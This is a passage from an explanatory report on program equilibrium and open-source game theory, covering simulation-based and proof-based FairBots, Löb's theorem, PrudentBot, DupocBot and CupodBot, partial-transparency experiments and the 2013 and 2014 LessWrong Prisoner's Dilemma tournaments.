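A program may also have private random numbers, which could let it deviate in ways the simulations don't reproduce. Cooper and colleagues' programs therefore treat reading a private number as a visible move that others can punish. Filan finds this an odd rule to coordinate on, since people might regard their private numbers as their own business. Oesterheld replies that programs could permit private draws in games where they do no harm. For example, a player choosing a password would have a good reason to use a private number.

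### Without shared random numbers

Without a shared list, each program can use its own list and pass it to the programs it simulates. The programs still halt, but each real program now simulates a different match. One may simulate a match in which a third player defects, and so join in the punishment, while another simulates steady cooperation and keeps cooperating.

Cooper and colleagues show how a player can exploit this in a game between three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, all three get 9, whatever the third does. With shared random numbers, full cooperation can be an equilibrium, because the other two can limit any pirate to 9 by hiring lawyers.

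Without them, pirate 1 can defect with probability 3/4, using the number right after the first number below ε to decide. Every simulation run from the same list uses the same number to decide, so pirate 1 defects either in all of those simulated rounds or in none. Each of the other two pirates therefore detects the defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other. Both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 averages 10.75. If they punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66.

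No other design that relies only on simulation can fix this. Cooper and colleagues proved it by giving each program a random depth, which is the length of its longest chain of simulations. A pirate can plan to defect whenever its depth is at least some number t. The others see this only when their own depth is at least t + 1. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Choose the largest t for which pirate 1's depth is at least t with probability 3/4 or more, and let pirate 1 defect from depth t.
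2. To deter this, pirate 2 must have a depth of at least t + 1 with probability 3/4 or more.
3. Now let pirate 2 defect from depth t + 1. By the same calculation, pirate 1 must have a depth of at least t + 2 with probability 3/4 or more.
4. This contradicts the choice of t.

The theorem excludes programs that threaten never to halt. It also leaves open exactly which outcomes simulation can support without shared random numbers.

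Simulating the opponent twice sometimes works better than simulating it once. In one game, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who then receives $6 and can either return $4 (the fair move) or keep everything (the greedy move). Suppose player 2's program just picks a move, and player 1's program simulates it once and sends the money if the simulated move is fair. If player 2 is greedy with probability g, it earns (1 − g)(2 + 4g) on average, which peaks at $2.25 when g = 1/4, compared with $2 for always being fair. If player 1 instead simulates twice and requires two fair moves, player 2's average becomes (1 − g)²(2 + 4g), which is highest at g = 0, so always being fair is best. Both simulations are sure to finish because player 2's program runs no simulations of its own.

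Two ordinary grounded FairBots cooperate with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma without a shared list. Cooper and colleagues also proved a folk theorem without shared numbers for games in which each player's payoff is the sum of one contribution from each player's move. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition when the temptation payoff is 4, because defecting then always gains 1 point, but not when it is 5, as it is here.

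### Joint simulation

In the programs above, each player runs its own simulations. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) instead gives both players a device that simulates their meeting and shows them the result before they move. Cooper and colleagues describe their shared-randomness programs as roughly a version of this device without a central operator.

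A single joint simulation does not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the simulated agents see no simulation of their own, an agent that sees one knows that it is not being simulated, so it defects.

The device works if it is recursive. With probability δ, each meeting, real or simulated, begins with a simulation of the whole set-up, including any simulations inside it. Otherwise the agents must move immediately. The agents see every nested result, but only the real moves earn points.

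Kovarik and colleagues proved that this setup is equivalent to a repeated game with discount factor δ. The real agents see exactly k nested simulations with probability δᵏ(1 − δ), so the moves that agents make after seeing k results have that weight. In a repeated game, the moves after k rounds have weight δᵏ. The weights differ only by the constant factor 1 − δ, which doesn't affect the best reply. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, and the real meeting corresponds to the last.

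Suppose both agents play grim trigger and one of them, having seen only cooperation, considers defecting. If that agent is real, which has probability 1 − δ, it gets 5 points. If it is a simulation, its defection sets off the trigger and the real agent gets 1. Defecting therefore earns 5(1 − δ) + δ = 5 − 4δ on average, compared with 3 for cooperating. Cooperation is at least as good if δ ≥ 1/2, the same threshold as for grim trigger in an ordinary match. With δ = 0.99, defecting earns only 1.04 on average.

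Thirding and *double halfing*, one version of halfing, give the agent the same probability of being real here. By the time the agent chooses, it knows how many simulations it has seen, and only one meeting in the whole chain can have that number. *Single halfing*, another version, generally gives a different probability because it puts more weight on possibilities in which the agent makes fewer choices. Causal reasoners can also accept the argument for cooperating, since a simulated move causes later agents to respond.

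Because of this equivalence, the device has the same problems as repeated games. If everyone knows that the device will never run more than 100 nested simulations, an agent that sees 100 results knows it is real and defects. By backward induction, agents that see 99, 98 and so on defect too. Grim trigger can also enforce unfair bargains, for example by making one agent accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues reply that players would have to agree to use the device, and are unlikely to agree unless they all expect to gain.

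### Opponents that always cooperate

The grounded FairBot gets 3 points against a program that always cooperates, when it could get 5 by defecting. Filan regards this as a serious weakness, because most things in the world are not agents and will not react to how they are treated.

Oesterheld replies that an opponent that always cooperates may be part of a more complicated plan. A designer could choose at random from a list of programs in which the first always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, the third only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. Suppose the designer picks the first with probability 10%, and each later program is nine-tenths as likely as the one before. A player who always defects gets 5 points against the first program and 1 against every other, for an average of 1.4, the same as against the grounded FairBot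 with ε = 0.1. Someone who faces the first program therefore has a reason to cooperate with it.

The weight this deserves depends on who wrote the opponent. Oesterheld thinks such a plan is plausible from someone who knows the research, but in a tournament he would expect perhaps 30% of entries not to work, and would try to exploit them. A designer could add a line that defects against any program that never uses its opponent's code. Oesterheld considers this a useful trick, not a real solution. The right move depends on whether the opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. The program could test this by defecting once in a repeated match, but not in a single round.

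*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* proposes a different fix. Each player receives a string of predictions, in which the first letter is the opponent's move, the second is the opponent's prediction of the player's move, and so on. A program that copies the first letter behaves much like the grounded FairBot. A more elaborate program also defects against any opponent that will cooperate despite predicting a defection. According to the post, this program exploits unconditional cooperators and still cooperates with itself. The post describes its argument as informal, and a commenter doubts that real programs could use the method. They would have to calculate the predictions themselves and check that the opponent follows the same scheme. Programs that can prove that much about each other could use the proof to cooperate directly.

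### Long chains and repeated draws

At ε = 0.01, two grounded FairBots need 99 nested simulations each on average, even though the result is always C. Oesterheld suggests that a program could first analyse both programs' code, as a compiler does. If it recognises two grounded FairBots, it can sample the length of the chain of simulations directly, or return C without running any.

With ε = 0.1, a chain exceeds 100 simulations about once in 42,000 runs, so a time limit that allows 100 simulations will rarely cause problems. But a chain exceeds 20 about 11% of the time, so if the limit allows only 20, a program that defects when it runs out of time could defect often.

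The program also needs fresh random numbers for each simulation. Many computers generate random numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value. If every simulation began with the same starting value, every copy would draw the same number. If that number were above ε, every copy would start another simulation, and the programs would never halt. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by passing each simulation the rest of a list of random numbers.

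### A failed attempt to remove the nested simulations

To avoid the chain, the forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* proposes a program that tests whether its opponent is "nice", meaning that the opponent won't defect against a program it predicts will cooperate. The program cooperates with nice opponents and defects against the rest.

The first version of the program simulates the opponent playing a program that always cooperates, and cooperates if the opponent does. The grounded FairBot passes this test quickly. But an exploiter can also pass by checking whether the program it faces still runs without an opponent's code. A program that always cooperates still runs, so the exploiter cooperates with it. The testing program crashes because it has no code to simulate, so the exploiter defects against it in the real match.

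The next version edits the opponent's code. It replaces every simulation of itself with the answer C, then checks whether the opponent could still return D. The grounded FairBot passes because it would now cooperate on both of its lines. This version initially approved a program that cooperates only with those that cooperate with unconditional defectors, because the edit replaced that simulation as well. Restricting the edit to simulations of the actual match-up solved this, but two failures remained:

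- Two copies of the testing program defect against each other. Neither contains a simulation to replace, so the edit changes nothing and neither copy can establish that the other is nice.
- A program can be nice and still defect. The post's example copies its opponent's simulated move but defects if the simulation takes longer than a second. The edit removes the slow simulation, so the program passes the test. In the real match it may run out of time.

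The grounded FairBot would also exceed the time limit whenever its chain of simulations ran too long. One commenter suggested giving each program a fixed number of computing steps, some of which it could pass on to its simulations. This would limit the total computation, but a program could detect that it was being simulated if it started with less than the full allowance.

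## A program that cooperates when it can prove cooperation

The grounded FairBot learns its opponent's move by running it, and needs a random stop to keep two copies from running each other forever. A program can also learn the move without running anything, by proving from the code what the move must be. Barasz and colleagues studied the simplest program that does this:

```
def fairbot(opponent):
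    if provable("opponent(fairbot) == C"):
        return C
    return D
```

This is the proof-based *FairBot*, which Vladimir Slepnev first analysed in an unpublished draft. Its proofs use *Peano Arithmetic* (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms also cover programs, because numbers can encode programs and arithmetic can describe each step a program takes.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because a proof of that cooperation exists, and defects against one that always defects, because no such proof exists. Two FairBots also cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. Such a proof would seem to have to show that one FairBot finds a proof that the other finds a proof, and so on without end. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two FairBots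 with a limit on proof length would do, and around 95% wrongly guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect.

### Löb's theorem

The result rests on a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write PA ⊢ φ for "PA proves the statement φ", and □φ for the statement "a proof of φ in PA exists", which is itself a statement about numbers. Löb's theorem is:

If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

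In words, if PA can prove that a proof of φ would make φ true, then PA can prove φ.

Although PA's proofs are reliable, PA can prove □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ is true") only when it can also prove φ. If it could prove □φ → φ for every φ, then by the theorem it would prove every statement, including the false ones.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself, much as CliqueBot's code contains itself:

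1. Construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then φ". A standard result in logic guarantees that one exists.
2. Suppose Ψ is provable. PA can check that proof step by step, so it also proves that Ψ is provable. Together with Ψ itself, this gives a proof of φ. So if Ψ is provable, φ is provable.
3. By assumption, if φ is provable, φ is true. So if Ψ is provable, φ is true. But this is Ψ itself, so PA has now proved Ψ.
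4. Since Ψ is provable, step 3 gives φ.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Suppose two designers write FairBots separately. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The first FairBot cooperates if a proof of B exists, so □B → A. In the same way, □A → B. PA can prove both, because they follow from the code.
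2. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of A and a proof of B, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
3. Steps 1 and 2 together give □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

The argument doesn't work for mutual defection, because FairBot has no instruction to defect when it finds a proof of defection. It defects only when its search for a proof of cooperation fails.

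Unlike CliqueBots, two FairBots cooperate even if their designers used different programming languages. Their axioms can even contradict each other. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot using PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with one using PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent".

If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. An opponent therefore gets 1 point if it defects, 3 if it cooperates and FairBot can prove that it does, and 0 if it cooperates but FairBot can't prove it. Any program that provably cooperates with FairBot is a best reply, so two FairBots are a program equilibrium. Against a program that always defects, FairBot gets 1 point, while the grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1 gets 0.9.

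### PrudentBot

Like the grounded FairBot, this FairBot doesn't exploit programs that always cooperate. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault. In their example, a person with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect friends. The virus could "defect" by mutating into something that puts the person in hospital. It won't, but nobody feels obliged to spread it in return.

Their improved program, *PrudentBot*, cooperates only if it finds two proofs:

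- a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot
- a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

| Opponent | FairBot's points | PrudentBot's points |
|---|---|---|
| Always C | 3 | 5 |
| Always D | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot needs the extra axiom to recognise FairBot. To prove that FairBot defects against "always defect", PrudentBot must prove that FairBot finds no proof that "always defect" cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that "always defect" cooperates. Gödel showed that PA cannot prove its own consistency, so PA alone cannot rule this out.

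A program of this kind also has to check how its opponent treats a third party. Suppose a program looks only for proofs about how the opponent treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then provably cooperates in return, so the program has the same evidence about FairBot as about "always cooperate" and cooperates with both.

PrudentBot is still not the best program against every opponent. TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with "always defect". PrudentBot gets 1 point against it, while "always cooperate" gets 3. More generally, Barasz and colleagues proved that if two programs of this kind ever behave differently, a third one exists that cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

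### The same proof as a story about earlier days

Many readers can follow the proof that two FairBots cooperate without seeing why a player would reason that way. The forum post *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* explains the reasoning using a different definition of a fair player, based on a suggestion by James Payor. A player *betrays* its opponent if it defects even though there is a proof that the opponent cooperates. A fair player cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent won't betray it.

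1. If a proof shows that an opponent cooperates, it also shows that the opponent doesn't betray the fair player. So a fair player cooperates with anyone who provably cooperates with it.
2. A fair player therefore never betrays anyone.
3. A fair player that can prove its opponent is fair can also prove that the opponent won't betray it, so it cooperates.

This argument doesn't use Löb's theorem, although showing that the two definitions of fairness are equivalent does.

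A comment on the post explains the proof as a sequence of days. It uses the *possible worlds* interpretation of provability, in which a statement is provable in one world if it is true in every world visible from there. Here each world is a day, and the world visible from it is the day before. Suppose a fair player defects today. Its opponent must have betrayed it yesterday, by defecting even though the player had cooperated two days ago. But the opponent is also fair, so it defected yesterday only because the player had betrayed it two days ago by defecting. The player cannot have both cooperated and defected on the same day, so neither of them ever defects.

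In the logic of provability, FairBot can see every earlier day, because PA can prove that anything it proves is provable. FairBot cooperates only if its opponent has cooperated on every earlier day, so it is grim trigger. If it could see only yesterday, it would be tit-for-tat, cooperating today if its opponent cooperated yesterday. FairBot cooperates on day 1 because there are no earlier days on which its opponent could have defected. Löb's theorem then becomes ordinary induction. If cooperation on all earlier days leads to cooperation today, there is cooperation every day.

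The move that a program makes in the real game is the one it settles on after enough days:

| Program | Opponent | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Later days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot | Always D | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot | FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot | Always C | C | C | D | D |

PrudentBot's extra axiom, that PA is consistent, amounts to ignoring day 1 in the table. FairBot would fail PrudentBot's check in plain PA, because it cooperates with "always defect" on day 1.

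Unlike the rounds of a repeated match, the days are stages of a calculation, and only the final move earns points. An opponent can't collect 5 points by defecting on day 1, and there is no last day on which it can defect safely. Tit-for-tat responds to a real defection one round late, while FairBot defects in the same round.

### A limit on the length of proofs

No program can determine in every case whether a statement has a proof, so FairBot as defined above might search forever. In 2019, Critch analysed a version called *DupocBot* ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which checks only proofs of up to k characters. Its counterpart, *CupodBot*, cooperates unless it finds a proof of up to k characters that its opponent defects.

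The limit on proof length can change the result. With k = 10 characters, CupodBot cooperates with "always defect" because the proof that its opponent defects doesn't fit. With k = 10⁹, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

Critch also proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Suppose the axioms prove that, for every large k, if φ has a proof of at most k characters, then φ is true. Then φ has a proof within that limit whenever k is large enough. If φ is "both DupocBots cooperate", the theorem implies mutual cooperation. If φ is "both CupodBots defect", it implies mutual defection, because CupodBot defects when it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. DupocBot therefore gets 3 points against its own copy and CupodBot gets 1, even though CupodBot seems more generous.

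The argument also works for programs that randomize. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. With q = 0.9, two copies both cooperate at least 80% of the time, or 81% if their random draws are independent.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects against CupodBot, which cooperates. They couldn't prove it by symmetry, because the proof checker inside both programs might treat the symbols C and D differently. Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem by building a proof system that treats them alike. It consists of PA, a symbol for each move, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which. The proof then goes as follows:

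1. Take any proof and exchange C and D throughout. The result is another valid proof of the same length.
2. Exchanging C and D in DupocBot's code produces CupodBot, and the reverse.
3. Exchanging C and D in the whole match therefore reverses both moves and makes the two programs trade places. But this is the same match seen from the other side, so the programs must play opposite moves.
4. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

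DupocBot gets 5 points and CupodBot gets 0, whatever the value of k. The result applies only to this proof system, while the original conjecture covered any system that meets some general conditions.

The story about days gives the same answer for versions without a length limit. On day 1, DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. Because of that defection, DupocBot defects on every later day. CupodBot defects only if DupocBot has defected on every earlier day, and DupocBot cooperated on day 1, so CupodBot cooperates from day 2 onwards.

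### Checking the proofs by computer

Proofs about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong. Duclaux and colleagues wrote theirs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Their work has about 159,000 lines, with about 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it, but readers need to trust ten definitions, an existing library of logic and Lean's checker rather than the agents.

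The work exposed a mistake in one of Critch and colleagues' examples, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They had stated that it cooperates with "always cooperate", but it defects against everyone once k is large enough. Whenever the program defects, "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true because its first half is false. A proof that the program defects would therefore make it defect, so by Löb's theorem it does defect.

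Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on an open question about how long a proof must be to show that a proof search fails. In one of these pairings, DupocBot plays a program that defects only if it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot. That program finds no such proof, so it cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot would need a proof of up to k symbols that no proof of up to k symbols shows that DupocBot is CupodBot. Nobody knows whether a proof that short exists.

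PrudentBot has the same problem. If both of its searches have the same length limit, it might get either 3 points or only 1 against a copy of itself. Its results in the earlier table are guaranteed only if the searches have no length limit.

### Cooperation with the simulating FairBot

The proof-based and simulation-based FairBots work so differently that they might be expected to fail against each other, as two versions of CliqueBot do. Oesterheld proved that they cooperate. The proof for DupocBot and the grounded FairBot, leaving out the length limit, is short:

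1. If there is a proof that the grounded FairBot cooperates with DupocBot, DupocBot cooperates.
2. If DupocBot cooperates, so does the grounded FairBot. It either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot's C.
3. So if there is a proof that the grounded FairBot cooperates, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.
4. DupocBot finds the proof and cooperates, and the grounded FairBot does the same.

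PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with the grounded FairBot, which cooperates with "always defect" with probability ε and so would fail a test that requires certain defection. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot requires only a proof that the opponent defects against "always defect" with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. If ε = 0.1 and θ = 0.95, PrudentBot defects and averages 1.4 points, while the grounded FairBot averages 0.9.

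Oesterheld also included a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies that its opponent cooperates. Any two of the four programs cooperate with each other, and each is a best reply to the others. His equilibrium result holds for ε up to 2/3 because his temptation payoff is 4. With a temptation payoff of 5, the limit is 1/3, as in the previous section.

Designers therefore don't have to agree on a method in advance. But the grounded FairBot has to simulate DupocBot's entire proof search, so a time limit could still prevent cooperation.

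### Proofs over a hundred rounds

Barasz and colleagues, Critch and colleagues, Oesterheld, and Duclaux and colleagues all analyse a single round. We can still work out what a proof-based program would have to prove in a repeated match.

The simplest extension would search before each round for a proof that the opponent, given the history so far, cooperates in this round. If both players use it, the proof for two FairBots applies to each round separately, and both get 300 points. Against this program, an opponent that cooperates 99 times and then defects gets 297 + 1 = 298 points, compared with 302 against tit-for-tat. No opponent can get more than 3 points in any round, so the best reply is to cooperate provably in all 100 rounds.

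A stricter program could require, before round 1, a proof that the opponent will cooperate in every round. This would be a mistake against an opponent that plays tit-for-tat for 99 rounds and then defects. The strict program would find no proof, defect from the start and get 104 points, while the program that searches for a proof before each round would get 298.

PrudentBot is harder to extend. In round 1, tit-for-tat cooperates with every program, including "always defect". If PrudentBot repeated its second test before every round, it would defect in round 1 and get only 104 points against tit-for-tat.

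PrudentBot would do better to use the second test only in round 100. After 99 rounds of mutual cooperation, tit-for-tat cooperates even with a program that is about to defect, so PrudentBot would defect in the last round and finish with 302 points. FairBot would not cooperate with such a program, so PrudentBot would cooperate with FairBot to the end.

To exploit "always cooperate" before round 100 without making tit-for-tat retaliate, PrudentBot would have to prove that defecting now won't change the opponent's later moves. The proof would have to cover every way the rest of the match could go.

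### Seeing only part of the code

All these programs read their opponent's exact code. In Duclaux and colleagues' model of partial transparency, a program receives only a belief that assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. They add a level of caution, α, to DupocBot. The adapted program searches for a proof of cooperation for each possible opponent, adds up the probabilities of the opponents for which it finds a proof, and cooperates if the total is at least α.

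For example, suppose the program assigns a 70% probability to its opponent being DupocBot and 30% to it being "always defect". It cooperates if α is 0.6 and defects if α is 0.8. The adapted DupocBot can lose to a defector, because its proofs may be about programs it isn't facing.

Duclaux and colleagues also worked out when partial information is useless. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for every program they might submit, every belief it might receive and every move, there is another program that looks the same to the opponent but makes that move.

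They proved that if both players have undetectable deviations, the moves in program equilibria without randomisation are exactly those in the Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. The proof is as follows:

1. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium, and consider the move that the opponent makes.
2. The player can switch to a program that looks the same but makes the best reply to that move.
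3. The opponent's program receives the same belief as before, so its move doesn't change.
4. If the switch raised the player's payoff, the original pair would not have been an equilibrium. So the player's original move was already a best reply.

If an opponent sees only a program's results on known test inputs, the program's designer can change what it does on every other input without the opponent detecting the change. A defection in round 100 against tit-for-tat is undetectable in the same way.

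### Experiments on transparency

Duclaux and colleagues used eight programs to measure the effect of transparency. Five were DupocBot, CupodBot, "always cooperate", "always defect" and a single-round "TitForTatBot", which copies what its opponent does against "always cooperate". The other three also choose by simulating their opponent against fixed programs. The payoffs were 3 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector.

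When the code was fully visible, the equilibria fell into three groups. Mutual cooperation always occurred in the first group, occurred 11/18 of the time in the second, and never occurred in the third. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players used DupocBot with probability at least 1/9.

In simulations where programs that score above average become more common, all 1,000 random starting populations reached full cooperation. In 955 of them, DupocBot survived alongside "always cooperate" and TitForTatBot, which earn just as much once everyone cooperates.

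Too many unconditional cooperators would make such a population vulnerable. If a fraction c of the population always cooperates and the rest are DupocBots, a program that always defects averages 3c points, which is more than the 2 points for mutual cooperation if c is above 2/3. With the payoffs used in this report, it averages 5c + (1 − c) = 1 + 4c points, which is more than the 3 points for mutual cooperation if c is above 1/2.

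For partial transparency, each program received a belief that gave more weight to programs similar to its actual opponent. The researchers measured similarity in two ways, by behaviour (how often two programs make different moves against the eight) and by code (how many edits it takes to turn one program into the other). They defined the transparency level as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes on average. The level is 0 if the information reveals nothing and 1 if it identifies the opponent, and they varied it in steps of 0.01.

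The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium:

| Caution α | Similarity of behaviour | Similarity of code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Outcomes changed abruptly at each threshold. With α = 0.8 and similarity of behaviour, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled and cooperated about 20% of the time.

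These numbers depend on the choice of programs. A pair counts as an equilibrium if neither player would do better by switching to another of the eight programs, which is a much weaker condition than neither doing better with any possible program. Adding two programs designed to defect against CupodBot or DupocBot specifically lowered the share of populations with fully visible code that reached full cooperation from 100% to 97.5%. The thresholds also assume a negative answer to the open question about proof length. If the answer is positive, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but each level of caution no longer has a single threshold.

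### When no proof can be found

The main practical objection to these programs is that they may never find the proofs they need. Barasz and colleagues accept that even versions that limit proof length may need impossibly long computations. DupocBot, as Critch and colleagues define it, tries every text in alphabetical order as a possible proof. With an alphabet of 50 characters, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 characters, and useful proofs are much longer.

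Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search doesn't matter. If two DupocBots try the known proof of their mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Existing proof software also uses shortcuts to find proofs. They conjecture that an ordinary computer could run two DupocBots until they cooperate, but leave this as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues' Lean work doesn't settle it, because they proved what the programs would do without running their searches.

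Trying a known proof first works only if someone has already found one. If an opponent's code is too tangled for anyone to analyse, DupocBot defects against it, even if the opponent cooperates. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in this, because it rewards designers for writing code that others can check. But the designer of a large neural network may have no checkable version to offer. Duclaux and colleagues regard the gap between their small programs and such networks as a major obstacle. They hope research into how networks work internally will help close it.

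Failing to find a proof can lose a program many points over 100 rounds. Suppose the opponent behaves exactly like tit-for-tat, but its code is unreadable. A DupocBot that searches for a proof before each round finds none, defects every time and gets 104 points.

The milder punishment from the CliqueBot section would help here too. The program could cooperate as long as it finds a proof before each round. The first time it finds none, it would switch to tit-for-tat for the rest of the match, but defect in rounds 99 and 100. It would get 300 points against the unreadable tit-for-tat. An opponent that provably cooperates throughout would also get 300, and any other opponent would get at most 298. The program would still deter a defection in the last round, but an opponent whose cooperation it can't prove could exploit it once. Against "always defect", for example, it would get 99 points instead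 of 100.

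## The 2014 hundred-round tournament with simulation

DupocBot defects against any opponent whose code it can't analyse, but a program can still run such code. In 2014, the forum LessWrong held a tournament for programs that could run their opponents' code. Eleven bots entered, all written in the programming language Haskell. Every match lasted 100 rounds, as the entrants knew, and the payoffs were the ones used here.

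A bot had five seconds to choose each move and defected if it ran out of time. While choosing, it could run its opponent against any program and on any history, including one for a future round, but it couldn't read the opponent's code.

In each stage, every bot played every other bot, and the organiser then removed the lower-scoring half. The stages continued until one bot remained or all the remaining bots tied. The organiser ran the whole tournament 1,000 times, and the bot that finished first most often won.

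Because players knew the length, the last few rounds were the main difficulty. Against tit-for-tat, a player who cooperates for 99 rounds and then defects gets 302 points. A bot that runs its opponent on an invented history of 99 mutual cooperations can detect that defection as early as round 1.

### The one-round contest of 2013

A year earlier, a contest on the same forum had given programs more access by letting them read their opponents' code, but each pair played only one round. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries, and the top three ignored the opponent's code and moved at random. Margaret Sy's winning program, which defected 80% of the time, scored 39 points. The next two cooperated or defected with equal probability and scored 38 and 36. Luck mattered a great deal, since three programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. When a participant ran the contest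 another 100 times, Sy's program averaged about 35 points and came third, behind two programs that nearly always defected. The two that chose with equal probability came sixth and seventh.

An opponent that simulated one of the random programs could get a C in the simulation, cooperate, and then face a D. The leader in the reruns instead exploited the time limit by waiting nine of its ten seconds before defecting, so an opponent that ran it twice ran out of time and scored nothing.

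### How the bots chose their moves

In 2014, three of the most successful bots asked roughly the same question before each move: would the opponent punish a defection?

CheeseBot worked through a list and used the first rule that applied:

1. If the opponent defected in the previous round, defect.
2. If the opponent doesn't defect against a program that always defects, defect.
3. If defecting now would lead the opponent to punish CheeseBot later, cooperate. CheeseBot tested this by running later rounds on a history in which it had just defected.
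4. If the opponent seems to copy the behaviour of whoever it faces, cooperate.
5. In the last round, cooperate.
6. Otherwise, defect.

DavidMonRoBot first tested whether its opponent used simulation. It ran the opponent for a short time against a program designed to make simulators run out of time. If the opponent still returned a move, DavidMonRoBot treated it as a non-simulator, looked a few rounds ahead and chose the moves that earned the most points. Against any other opponent it played tit-for-tat. It spent only a few hundred milliseconds on simulation, so that other bots could simulate it without running out of time.

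VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot (FarseerBot) defected if either player had ever defected. Otherwise it simulated the opponent's next move twice, once as if FarseerBot had cooperated in the current round and once as if it had defected. If the opponent wouldn't punish the defection, or the simulation didn't finish, FarseerBot defected. In round 100, it also checked whether the opponent defected against programs that betray their partners at the end, and defected if the opponent didn't.

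TatForTit reversed tit-for-tat by copying the opponent's next move instead of its last one. In round 1, for example, it simulated the opponent's round 2 move, assuming both had cooperated in round 1, and played that move. From round 3 on, it defected if its own previous move differed from the opponent's move one round earlier. Otherwise it predicted the opponent's next move, assuming that the opponent cooperated in the current round and that TatForTit repeated its own last move. This assumption was probably a mistake, since an entrant whose description fits TatForTit reported having typed two values in the wrong order.

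The other two bots stayed closer to tit-for-tat. SimHatingTitForTat ran no simulations. It cooperated in round 1 and then played tit-for-tat. If the opponent ever deviated from tit-for-tat, SimHatingTitForTat defected for the rest of the match.

TwoFacedTit ran its opponent against a program that simulates and copies whoever it faces. If the opponent was also a simulator, the two programs would simulate each other until time ran out. TwoFacedTit cooperated if the run took more than 10 milliseconds, since the opponent might be simulating TwoFacedTit too. Against faster opponents, it played tit-for-tat until round 100, when it defected.

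The remaining five bots were AnderBot, Pip, SwitchBot, SimpleTFTseerBot and DefectBot, which always defected. Pip used almost 500 lines of code to sort its opponents into types, and the organiser never fully worked out how. Pip defected against a copy of itself, whereas eight of the eleven bots always cooperated with their copies.

### The results

| Runs | Result |
|---|---|
| 963 | CheeseBot, DavidMonRoBot and FarseerBot tied |
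| 32 | TatForTit won outright |
| 5 | CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot tied |

CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot therefore shared first place overall, with FarseerBot third and TatForTit fourth. In the three-way ties, the finalists cooperated in every round, so each scored 300 points in each of its two matches and the organiser had no lower-scoring half to eliminate.

TatForTit reached the second stage in only 36 runs, but won 32 of them. In those 32, FarseerBot had gone out in the first stage, and TatForTit, CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot were the last three. Their matches went the same way every time:

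| Match | Defections | Points |
|---|---|---|
| TatForTit against CheeseBot | TatForTit in round 98, both in rounds 99 and 100 | 298 to 293 |
| TatForTit against DavidMonRoBot | TatForTit in round 99, both in round 100 | 300 to 295 |
| CheeseBot against DavidMonRoBot | None | 300 to 300 |

The totals were 598 for TatForTit, 595 for DavidMonRoBot and 593 for CheeseBot, so CheeseBot was eliminated. TatForTit then beat DavidMonRoBot 300 to 295 again and won the run.

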